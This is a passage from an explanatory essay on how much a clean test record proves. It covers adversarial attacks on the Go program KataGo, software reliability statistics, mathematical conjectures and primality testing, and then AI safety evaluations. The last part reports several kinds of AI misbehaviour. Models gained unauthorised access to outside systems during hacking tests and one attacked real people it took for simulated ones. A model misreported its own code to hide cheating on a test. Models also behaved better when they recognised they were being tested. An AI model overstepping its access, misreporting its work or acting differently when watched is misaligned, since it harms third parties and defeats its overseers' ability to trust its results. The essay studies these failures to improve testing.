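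The May 2024 network was the newest the researchers attacked. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so their results do not show whether the networks of 2025 and 2026 resist the ring attack. The earlier patches are a reason to doubt that they do, and a good score against the published adversaries would not remove that doubt.

### Are these programs superhuman?

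*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally had a stronger title, which described Go as "unsolved". The author changed it after commenters objected that nobody had ever solved Go.

One commenter also thought it misleading to say that humans had beaten KataGo, because they had carried out a strategy that another program found using substantial computation and unlimited access to KataGo's network. The author compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, where nobody would credit the computer with the win. The commenter partly agreed but said that if the player could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times, it would be hard to say whose victory it was.

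An opponent with access to a program is much more likely to find its weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before. Using the attack requires much less access than finding it. Pelrine had no access to the inner workings of the program he beat 14 times, and the adversary won games against Leela Zero while still predicting its moves with KataGo's network. Limited access protected these programs only until someone published the method. As with exploitability in poker, KataGo has the weakness regardless of how anyone found it.

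The later attacks were harder for a person to copy. *Positional adversarial training* reports that Pelrine needed more than twenty attempts to beat the December 2023 network with one version of the ring when KataGo used 512 search steps. With the larger ring, he won on the third attempt against 4,096 steps. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo did not search. The patches may therefore have made KataGo safer against people while leaving it open to trained adversaries.

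Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard than winning matches. An all-knowing observer can choose any moment for a person of ordinary skill to take over from the program. If the person, without hindsight, would then consistently do much better than the program, the program is not "human-robust". None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur could take over during a ring attack and capture the group inside.

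Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that his team had started calling the programs "typically superhuman". Wu called them "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Both descriptions fit the evidence, since KataGo would still beat any professional who played ordinary Go but loses some groups that a novice could save.

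## What a long run of successes can establish

A program that has played 1,000 games without losing could still lose about three games in every thousand. To see why, let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given the clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate left satisfies

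e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a system used a billion times would fail about 3 million times. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that.

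The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of failing during the test. It is not the probability that this particular system's rate is below the limit, which also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test began.

### Software that must almost never fail

Critical equipment on an airliner should cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

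By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single copy. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. They thought developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

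Even a successful airliner's full flight history is not enough to show that its flight-control system meets the requirement. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, report that the Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours each, and that the flight-control systems of Airbus fleets had apparently never had a critical failure. For the A320 family, that is roughly 150 million hours without such a failure, which puts the failure rate below about 2 in 100 million hours, a limit 20 times higher than the requirement allows.

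Developers usually fix the faults they find, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each of them makes less difference. In a command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in one experimental program's test data and calculated that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard. Finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

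Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each version fails independently once in 100,000 hours, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But different programmers tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs, much as several Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing may not reveal the problem in a highly reliable system. Butler and Finelli note that if two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see it. Someone who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

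Systems that act rarely are much easier to test than a flight-control program, which handles ten or more inputs every second. If a system has to act only once a day, and testers can simulate each occasion in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a test of about 16 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the argument of their earlier paper still valid, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that some readers had taken from that paper, because how much testers can establish varies by system.

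### The part played by prior belief

Bayesian methods give a direct estimate of how likely a system is to keep working. They begin with a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and use the results to update it. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini start with an assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

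t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

An assessor who starts with a more favourable prior ends up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor would have to believe in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of running for another million without one. In one of their examples, the assessor had put the chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

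### The probability of perfection

It is hard to believe that a complicated program with faults will fail only once in a billion hours, and it may be easier to believe that a simple program has no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a simple program "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long people use it. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody expected it to be free of faults. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software.

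Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup is imperfect. Even if an imperfect backup failed every time the main system did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby proved that this multiplication is valid when the assessor knows both numbers, because a perfect backup handles even the difficult situations. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates like this would be a mistake, because a difficult situation might defeat both systems.

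Confidence that a system is perfect also makes it easier to predict whether it will fail during its working life. Zhao and colleagues calculate that we can be 99 per cent confident that a system will survive 100 demands only if its failure rate is no higher than about one in 10,000 demands. For 10,000 demands, the limit is about one in a million. But someone who is 99 per cent confident that the system is perfect can be equally confident that it will survive any number of demands.

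A clean record can raise the probability of perfection, provided that the assessor had some reason to think perfection possible. Suppose the system is either perfect, with prior probability θ, or has a fault that makes it fail with probability q at each use. A perfect system always passes n tests, while a faulty one passes them all with probability (1 − q)^n. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of perfection after n clean uses is

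θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n).

| Clean uses | Prior 50%, fault shows once in 1,000 uses | Prior 1%, fault shows once in 1,000 uses | Prior 50%, fault shows once in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 3% | 50.0% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 17% | 50.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 50.2% |

Suppose a system is either perfect or has a fault that shows on average once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 uses without a failure, an assessor who started with a 50 per cent belief that the system is perfect would reach about 95 per cent, but one who started at 1 per cent would reach only about 17 per cent. An assessor who thought perfection impossible would stay at zero. If the fault shows only once in a million uses, even 10,000 uses without a failure are almost no evidence of perfection.

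In practice, nobody knows how often an undiscovered fault would cause a failure. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) therefore uses the value of q that gives the worst prediction. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared during the test, and one that causes them extremely rarely will probably not do so soon, so the worst case lies in between. Suppose the assessor starts at even odds that the system is fault-free and wants a prediction for a period as long as the test. In the worst case, the fault had a 41 per cent chance of getting through the test undetected, and the system has an 83 per cent chance of surviving the next period. With a 90 per cent prior, this minimum chance of survival is 97 per cent. The minimum falls towards the prior as the assessor looks further ahead.

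The prior needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification that people have good reason to trust, and a proof that the software meets it. Rushby's *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) outlines a theory in which following a certification standard gives confidence that software has no faults, which in turn supports a cautious prediction that it will not fail. That would help explain why the aviation guidelines ask for good development practice and set no numerical target for software errors. But Rushby was still proposing to test the theory, and there was little data to support particular numbers. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people were not recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Errors found in endgame databases for chess and checkers suggest that the equivalent rate for computed results is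 well above zero.

### Conservative estimates for self-driving cars

Few assessors could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that this car meets its design goal". The method then uses whichever prior fitting this statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

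Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to whether a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. An earlier RAND Corporation study used the same reasoning as the rule of three to conclude that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim.

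Suppose instead that the designers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that they have succeeded. The most pessimistic prior that fits this belief puts 90 per cent on a car that only just meets the goal and 10 per cent on one that is barely more dangerous than a human driver. Let ε be the fatality rate the designers aim for, p the rate the assessor wants to rule out and θ the prior confidence. After n miles without a fatality, the assessor's confidence that the car is safe enough is

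θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

If the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its design goal, confidence reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles. Starting with only 10 per cent, it takes 476 million. The initial 90 per cent therefore needs good evidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Even then, no amount of clean driving would support the claim that the car is safer than its design goal, because the assessor has given no grounds for believing that.

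A single fatality can greatly increase the distance required. For a claim of about 4 fatalities per billion miles, again with 90 per cent prior confidence, the distance rises from roughly 190 million miles to 3.9 billion. The most pessimistic prior is now one in which a car that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car did not meet its goal.

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo's self-driving cars had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads, less than a tenth of the RAND figure. Even 275 million miles might not be enough, because a company's total usually combines several versions of its software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the version the claim is about. Some evidence can carry over if there is good reason to think that a new version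 is no worse. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and then receives new software. An assessor who is 99 per cent confident that the new version is at least as safe needs another 19 million miles without a fatality, while one who is only 80 per cent confident needs another 170 million. The same figures apply if the car moves to a new city.

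The kind of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that decides whether a car's safety system should intervene. The software can raise a false alarm or miss a real hazard, but its logs may record only that it made an error. In one scenario, an analysis that distinguished between the two kinds of error required about a thousand times as many error-free decisions to restore confidence after an error as one that did not. The simpler analysis was dangerously optimistic, even though it used a method meant to be conservative.

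### What the calculations assume

If a program's 1,000 test games are 50 different games, each repeated 20 times, they amount to only 50 independent trials. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 6 per cent, not 0.3 per cent.

Doubts about independence can even make a very long clean record a reason to trust a system less. Suppose an assessor is 99.9 per cent sure that a system fails independently about once in a million uses. The assessor gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to the possibility that it fails much more often but was tested only in easy conditions, where it never fails. A clean run of ten million uses has a one-in-22,000 chance in the first case and is certain in the second. After such a run, the assessor should be about 96 per cent sure that the conditions were easy and that the system fails much more often than once in a million uses elsewhere.

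Salako and Muhammad find the same pattern in a more realistic model. Worst-case confidence rises at first as the run of successes grows, but eventually falls towards zero if the assessor has any doubt that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that confidence can instead approach certainty when the record contains some failures. This makes some sense, since a few scattered failures are evidence that the test conditions were hard enough to cause them.

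The test conditions must also match the conditions of actual use. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a failure rate measured in one environment to predict the rate in a different one.

Testers also have to notice failures when they happen. If they miss nine out of ten, n trials without an observed failure limit the true failure rate only to about 30/n. A car that brakes and avoids a collision may not have needed to brake, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. In chess, a draw looks like a success for both players even if White overlooked a forced win.

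Any change to the system can also invalidate its record, because even a repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a repair could make the system, and they conclude that it can be trusted only after the software has run for a long time without a failure. Developers who fix every fault as it appears may therefore have years of test results but only a short clean record for the current version.

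### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Suppose a program loses only if its opponent plays a particular sequence of twelve moves, and ordinary opponents choose each of those moves one time in ten. The losing line then comes up once in 10^12 games. It has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a million test games, so the program will almost certainly pass. The rule of three then puts the failure rate below 3 in a million, which is correct, since the true rate is far lower. But if the program always replies in the same way, an opponent who knows the line can beat it every game.

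The test measured an average over ordinary play:

failure rate = Σ D(x) f(x),

where D(x) is how often the opponent's sequence of moves x comes up, and f(x) is 1 if the program loses to it and 0 otherwise. The opponent cannot change f, which depends on the program, but can put all the weight in D on a sequence for which f is 1. A clean record puts a limit on the average and says almost nothing about sequences that ordinary opponents hardly ever play.

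Ordinary opponents would need about 3 × 10^12 games, or 95 years at a thousand games per second, to have a 95 per cent chance of playing the line by accident. An adversary can find it much faster if partial success is visible. If each correct move clearly worsened the program's position, the adversary could try ten moves at each of the twelve steps and find the whole line in at most 120 attempts. Real weaknesses are rarely so easy to find, but the adversaries that beat KataGo also improved by learning from earlier games. One of them found the ring attack this way, even though large rings hardly ever matter in ordinary games.

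Varying its replies would partly protect the program. If it chose at random between two equally good moves at five points along the losing line, and only one move in each pair stayed on that line, the opponent would succeed in one game out of 32.

A perfect program has no losing line for an opponent to find. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a program's failure rate depends on how often each kind of demand arises, whereas its freedom from faults does not. An assurance that a program is perfect therefore also holds against an adversary who can make only the kinds of demand it covers. But a clean record in ordinary play gives that assurance hardly any support. If an assessor starts with even odds between a perfect program and one with the twelve-move weakness, a million clean games would raise the probability of perfection from 50 per cent to 50.000025 per cent.

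## When mathematics has relied on evidence short of proof

Mathematicians, too, have trusted patterns that held in every case they checked but later failed. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers from 1 to any limit of 2 or more, at least half have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails for some limits and estimated that one was near 10^361. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka found the smallest limit for which it fails, 906,150,257.

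In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that a running total, M(n), always lies between −√n and √n for n above 1. Each number up to n adds 1 to the total if it is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and changes nothing if some prime divides it twice. From n = 200 to 10^14, M(n) stays within 0.58√n of zero, well inside the conjectured bounds. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that M(n) sometimes exceeds 1.06√n, though they did not find a specific n for which it does.

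In a third pattern, the formula li(x) overestimates π(x), the number of primes up to x, for every x anyone has checked. For example, it gives about 78,628 primes below a million, while the actual number is 78,498. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often.

| Claim | Checked without exception | First exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | up to 906,150,256 | 906,150,257 |
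| Mertens's conjecture | up to 10^16 | unknown, but below e^(1.59 × 10^40) |
| π(x) is less than li(x) | up to 10^19 | unknown, probably near 1.4 × 10^316 |

Checking every number up to 10^19 covered only 6 per cent of the distance to the expected exception, measured in ln x, which is about 44 at 10^19 and 728 at the exception. This scale matters because the difference π(x) − li(x), divided by √x / ln x, is roughly −1 plus a sum of waves that rise and fall with ln x. Each wave comes from a zero of the Riemann zeta function, a point where the function equals zero. The difference becomes positive only when many waves peak almost together.

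Theory was a better guide than calculation to whether Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures were true. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that each conjecture would require exact numerical relations between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and nobody had any reason to expect such relations.

Solved games can mislead in the same way. Kharma and Schintke calculated the values of single-row Go boards. Their solver, Sanko, also found the superko value of 4×7 Go.

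| Length of the row | Values |
|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 9 to 12 | 0, 1, 2, 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 0, 1, 2, 1 |
| 17 and 18 | 0, 1 |

From length 9 to 15 the values repeat 0, 1, 2, 2, which predicts 2 for length 16, but the value is 1. Only three of those seven values tested the pattern, because the first four defined it. A different rule fits every value in the table. The values for lengths that are multiples of four fall by one point each time, from 4 at length 4 to 1 at length 16, and the values for the other lengths repeat 0, 1, 2. This rule predicts 2 for length 19 and 0 for length 20. Nobody has solved either board, and this rule may fail too.

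### Conjectures that held

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of his zeta function, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, have real part 1/2. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed this for more than 12 trillion zeros. Littlewood, who knew how long such patterns can hold before failing, thought the hypothesis was false. But Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof of a close analogue in another part of mathematics gave it theoretical support. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

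Fermat's last theorem also held up. It states that no nth power of a positive whole number is the sum of two others when n is greater than 2. Researchers had checked it for exponents up to 4 million before Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. Leonhard Euler had proposed a natural extension of the theorem, which implied that four fifth powers could not add up to a fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved it in 1966 by finding that 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

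A finite check can be part of a proof when a theorem covers all the remaining cases. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His theoretical argument works only for numbers above 10^27, but he and Platt had already checked all the smaller ones by computer.

Open conjectures sometimes turn out to be false. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of recent AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 78 of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

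These figures are only a rough guide to the chance that a well-supported conjecture is false. Solved problems are not a random sample. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the remaining 3,600 or so could be mostly true or mostly false. For many other announcements, nobody even knows how many problems the model tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". The share would also be too high if AI were unusually good at finding counterexamples. djbinder found no sign of this, and Gowers (2026) points out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models find difficult proofs too.

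A counterexample also does not always overturn a confident belief, because experts had no firm view on some of the problems. Others are long-standing conjectures, such as Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample to that claim in May 2026. A fair estimate for chess or 7×7 Go would have to be based on conjectures with comparable evidence behind them, rather than on all solved problems.

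### Random checks that deserve near-certainty

Some random checks justify far more confidence than trillions of confirmed cases. The best-known is the Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large primes. To test an odd number n, the software writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd, and picks a random number a, called the base, between 1 and n − 1. It finds the remainder when a^d is divided by n, then squares it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1.

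This follows from two facts about primes. For a prime n, a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. So if the remainders reach 1 from anything other than 1 or n − 1, or never reach it, n cannot be prime.

The Miller–Rabin test can prove that 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, is composite. Since 560 = 2^4 × 35, the test with base 2 computes 2^35, 2^70, 2^140 and 2^280, which leave remainders 263, 166, 67 and 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1. The square of 67 also leaves remainder 1, so 561 is composite, and anyone can check this proof. Passing the test would not have proved 561 prime, because ten of the 560 possible bases fail to show that it is composite.

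Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that for every odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases fail in this way. The chance that a composite number passes k independent trials is therefore at most

(1/4)^k = 4^−k.

With 40 trials this is less than 1 in 10^24. A silent processor error during the test is a much larger risk.

As with the rule of three, the figure is not the probability that a number that passed is composite. Only about one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 binary digits is prime, so after five trials the theorem alone would allow up to a quarter of the numbers that pass to be composite, but after 40 trials the rarity of primes no longer matters.

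The guarantee holds for the worst possible n because the person checking chooses the bases at random after n is fixed. If an adversary can predict the bases, the guarantee disappears. In 1995 François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite number that passes the test for every prime base below 307. In 2018 Martin Albrecht and colleagues showed that this was a practical problem by building composites that always passed the tests in several cryptographic libraries. Another library, OpenSSL, advertised an error rate of 2^−80, but they built composites that passed its default test one time in 16. OpenSSL ran only a small number of trials, which was adequate for randomly chosen numbers but not for numbers chosen by an attacker.

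A simpler test shows why one flaw can guarantee many. Suppose that for some n, a base b with no factor in common with n breaks the rule that b^(n−1) leaves remainder 1. For any base a that obeys the rule,

(ab)^(n−1) = a^(n−1) × b^(n−1),

which leaves the same remainder as b^(n−1), so ab breaks the rule too. Every base that hides the flaw therefore has a partner that reveals it, and at least half of all bases reveal it. A few composites, including 561, have no such b, which is why Rabin's test needs the extra squaring steps and a longer proof.

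No comparable theorem covers sampled games. Nobody knows how to derive many losing lines of checkers from a single one, so random games can still miss a program's only weakness.

Random spot checks can work for games if someone already has a proof. The PCP theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, shows how to rewrite any proof so that reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits exposes a false claim at least half the time. The rewriting spreads any error through the whole text. But it has to start from a complete proof, so it saves work only in checking a solution, not in finding one.

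The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has also changed the status of an older test. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that trying every base up to a certain limit would prove a number prime, provided that a generalised form of the hypothesis was true. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's library includes the form Miller's test needs, which concerns Dirichlet L-functions. Under a limit that Eric Bach later calculated, testing a 1,024-bit number takes about a million bases. Testing forty random bases already makes a wrong result less likely than a fault in most computers, but passing the test for all million now proves the number prime.

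### Whether near-certainty is enough

The philosopher Don Fallis argued in a series of papers beginning in the 1990s that mathematicians have no epistemic reason (one concerning knowledge or truth) to reject probabilistic proofs. They already accept proofs that omit steps, proofs too long for most readers to check and proofs that depend on computers, all of which can carry a higher risk of error than 40 trials of the Miller–Rabin primality test.

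Errors in ordinary proofs are common enough to make this a serious argument, although *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* observes that the conclusion of a flawed proof is usually true. This partly supports Fallis, because it suggests that mathematicians' confidence in a theorem often rests on more than its published proof.

Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that acceptable proofs are what he called transferable, meaning that a relevant expert can be convinced by the proof alone, without trusting its author. A list of 40 bases for which a number passed a primality test is not transferable. A dishonest author could have tried thousands of bases and published the 40 that worked. Readers can't tell from the list whether the bases were chosen at random, so they have to trust the author.

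Experts can choose 40 new bases and run the test themselves, but their own trials would then convince them, and the published list would only have suggested the experiment. Jeffrey Jackson objected in the same year that randomised arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. An author could also announce the number to be tested and then take the bases from a public lottery held afterwards, so readers would have to trust the author much less.

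The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a hard case for Easwaran's standard because no expert is going to be convinced by reading it. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that he published no ordinary paper in English. His attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

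But experts do not have to trust Alpöge or Claude either. Sutherland published the proof as a single file with instructions for checking it, and one checker accepted it in under four minutes on a large machine. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the proof's final line matches the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran several checkers written independently in different programming languages.

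Such precautions became more important during 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, as Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The result is transferable in the sense that matters most for trust, since the file contains everything a sceptic needs to check it, but it gives almost no understanding of why the hypothesis is true.

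A match record does not meet either philosopher's standard for showing that a program plays perfectly. Fallis defends methods with a proven limit on the chance of error, and a record of wins does not provide one. Readers also have to trust whoever chose the opponents and decided which games to publish. Their confidence would depend on nobody having found a weakness, as it does with many cryptographic schemes. By contrast, anyone with Cepheus's strategy and enough computing time can recalculate its exploitability.

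A safety test can come close to both standards if it is used to support a claim about how often a system fails. If a system fails on at least one in a thousand inputs from a stated source, its chance of passing 55,500 independent random tests from that source is below 4^−40, the same limit as for 40 Miller–Rabin trials. The testers could draw the inputs by public lottery after the developers freeze the system, and let others repeat the test.

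The tests still cannot establish that the system never fails, because they could easily miss a very rare fault. Sampling could rule out such a fault only if a theorem like Rabin's showed that a system with one bad input must have many. No such theorem can hold for software in general, because a programmer can easily write a system that fails only when it receives one secret phrase.

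## How far the lessons carry over to tests of AI safety

Game-playing programs are unusually easy to test. Fixed rules determine every legal position, and each game has a clear result. Testers can freeze a program while they study it, and a Go program does not play differently because someone is testing it. Experts still misjudged KataGo for years, and none of these advantages holds fully for the AI models that companies now release.

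### What game testers could take for granted

Testers of an AI model build an environment to resemble the real one, but the two can differ in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Two correct proofs for the 4×7 Go board disagreed because they used different rules, whereas in these four cases the testers were mistaken about the conditions of their own tests.

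The winner of a checkers game is clear, but deciding whether a model did what it should can take an investigation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests of model capabilities. It treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A model's account of its work can also mislead graders. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and at first mistook some reports of cheating for grading errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, which hid what the code was doing.

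A language model has a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many to search. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small research models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. That allows about 2.6 × 10^23 inputs of just five tokens, some 500 times the number of positions in checkers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

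As with self-driving cars, test results for one version of an AI model may not hold for the next. Developers can freeze a model, but they soon replace it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, ten weeks after the date on its *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests on the previous version. One model can also be part of several different systems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

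### Models that recognise a test

KataGo's network receives the board and the rules, which look the same in a test as in any other game. But language models can often tell from the details of a task that it is probably a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

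A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a narrower measure that Anthropic used. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge then scored each one. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 per cent. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

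Without such an estimate, good results are harder to interpret. If a new model breaks the rules of a test much less often than its predecessor, it may be better behaved, or it may recognise more often that it is being tested.

peralice found some evidence that recognition matters. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs of one test. When the instructions also stated that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one test environment.

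A model that thinks it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

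A bad result is therefore still evidence of a problem, much as a successful attack on a poker program proves that it has a weakness, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, and that it thinks so in 960 of 1,000 tests. Only the other 40 tests are informative about its ordinary behaviour. If all 40 are clean, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 7.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if all 1,000 tests were informative. AISI's 96 per cent figure does not justify an assumption this pessimistic, but nobody has shown how far it should be relaxed.

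In April 2026 AISI reported that two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, had not spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. AISI called this encouraging but not enough to conclude that models would never do so, because the two models might have recognised the tests and AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

### Better scores without better behaviour

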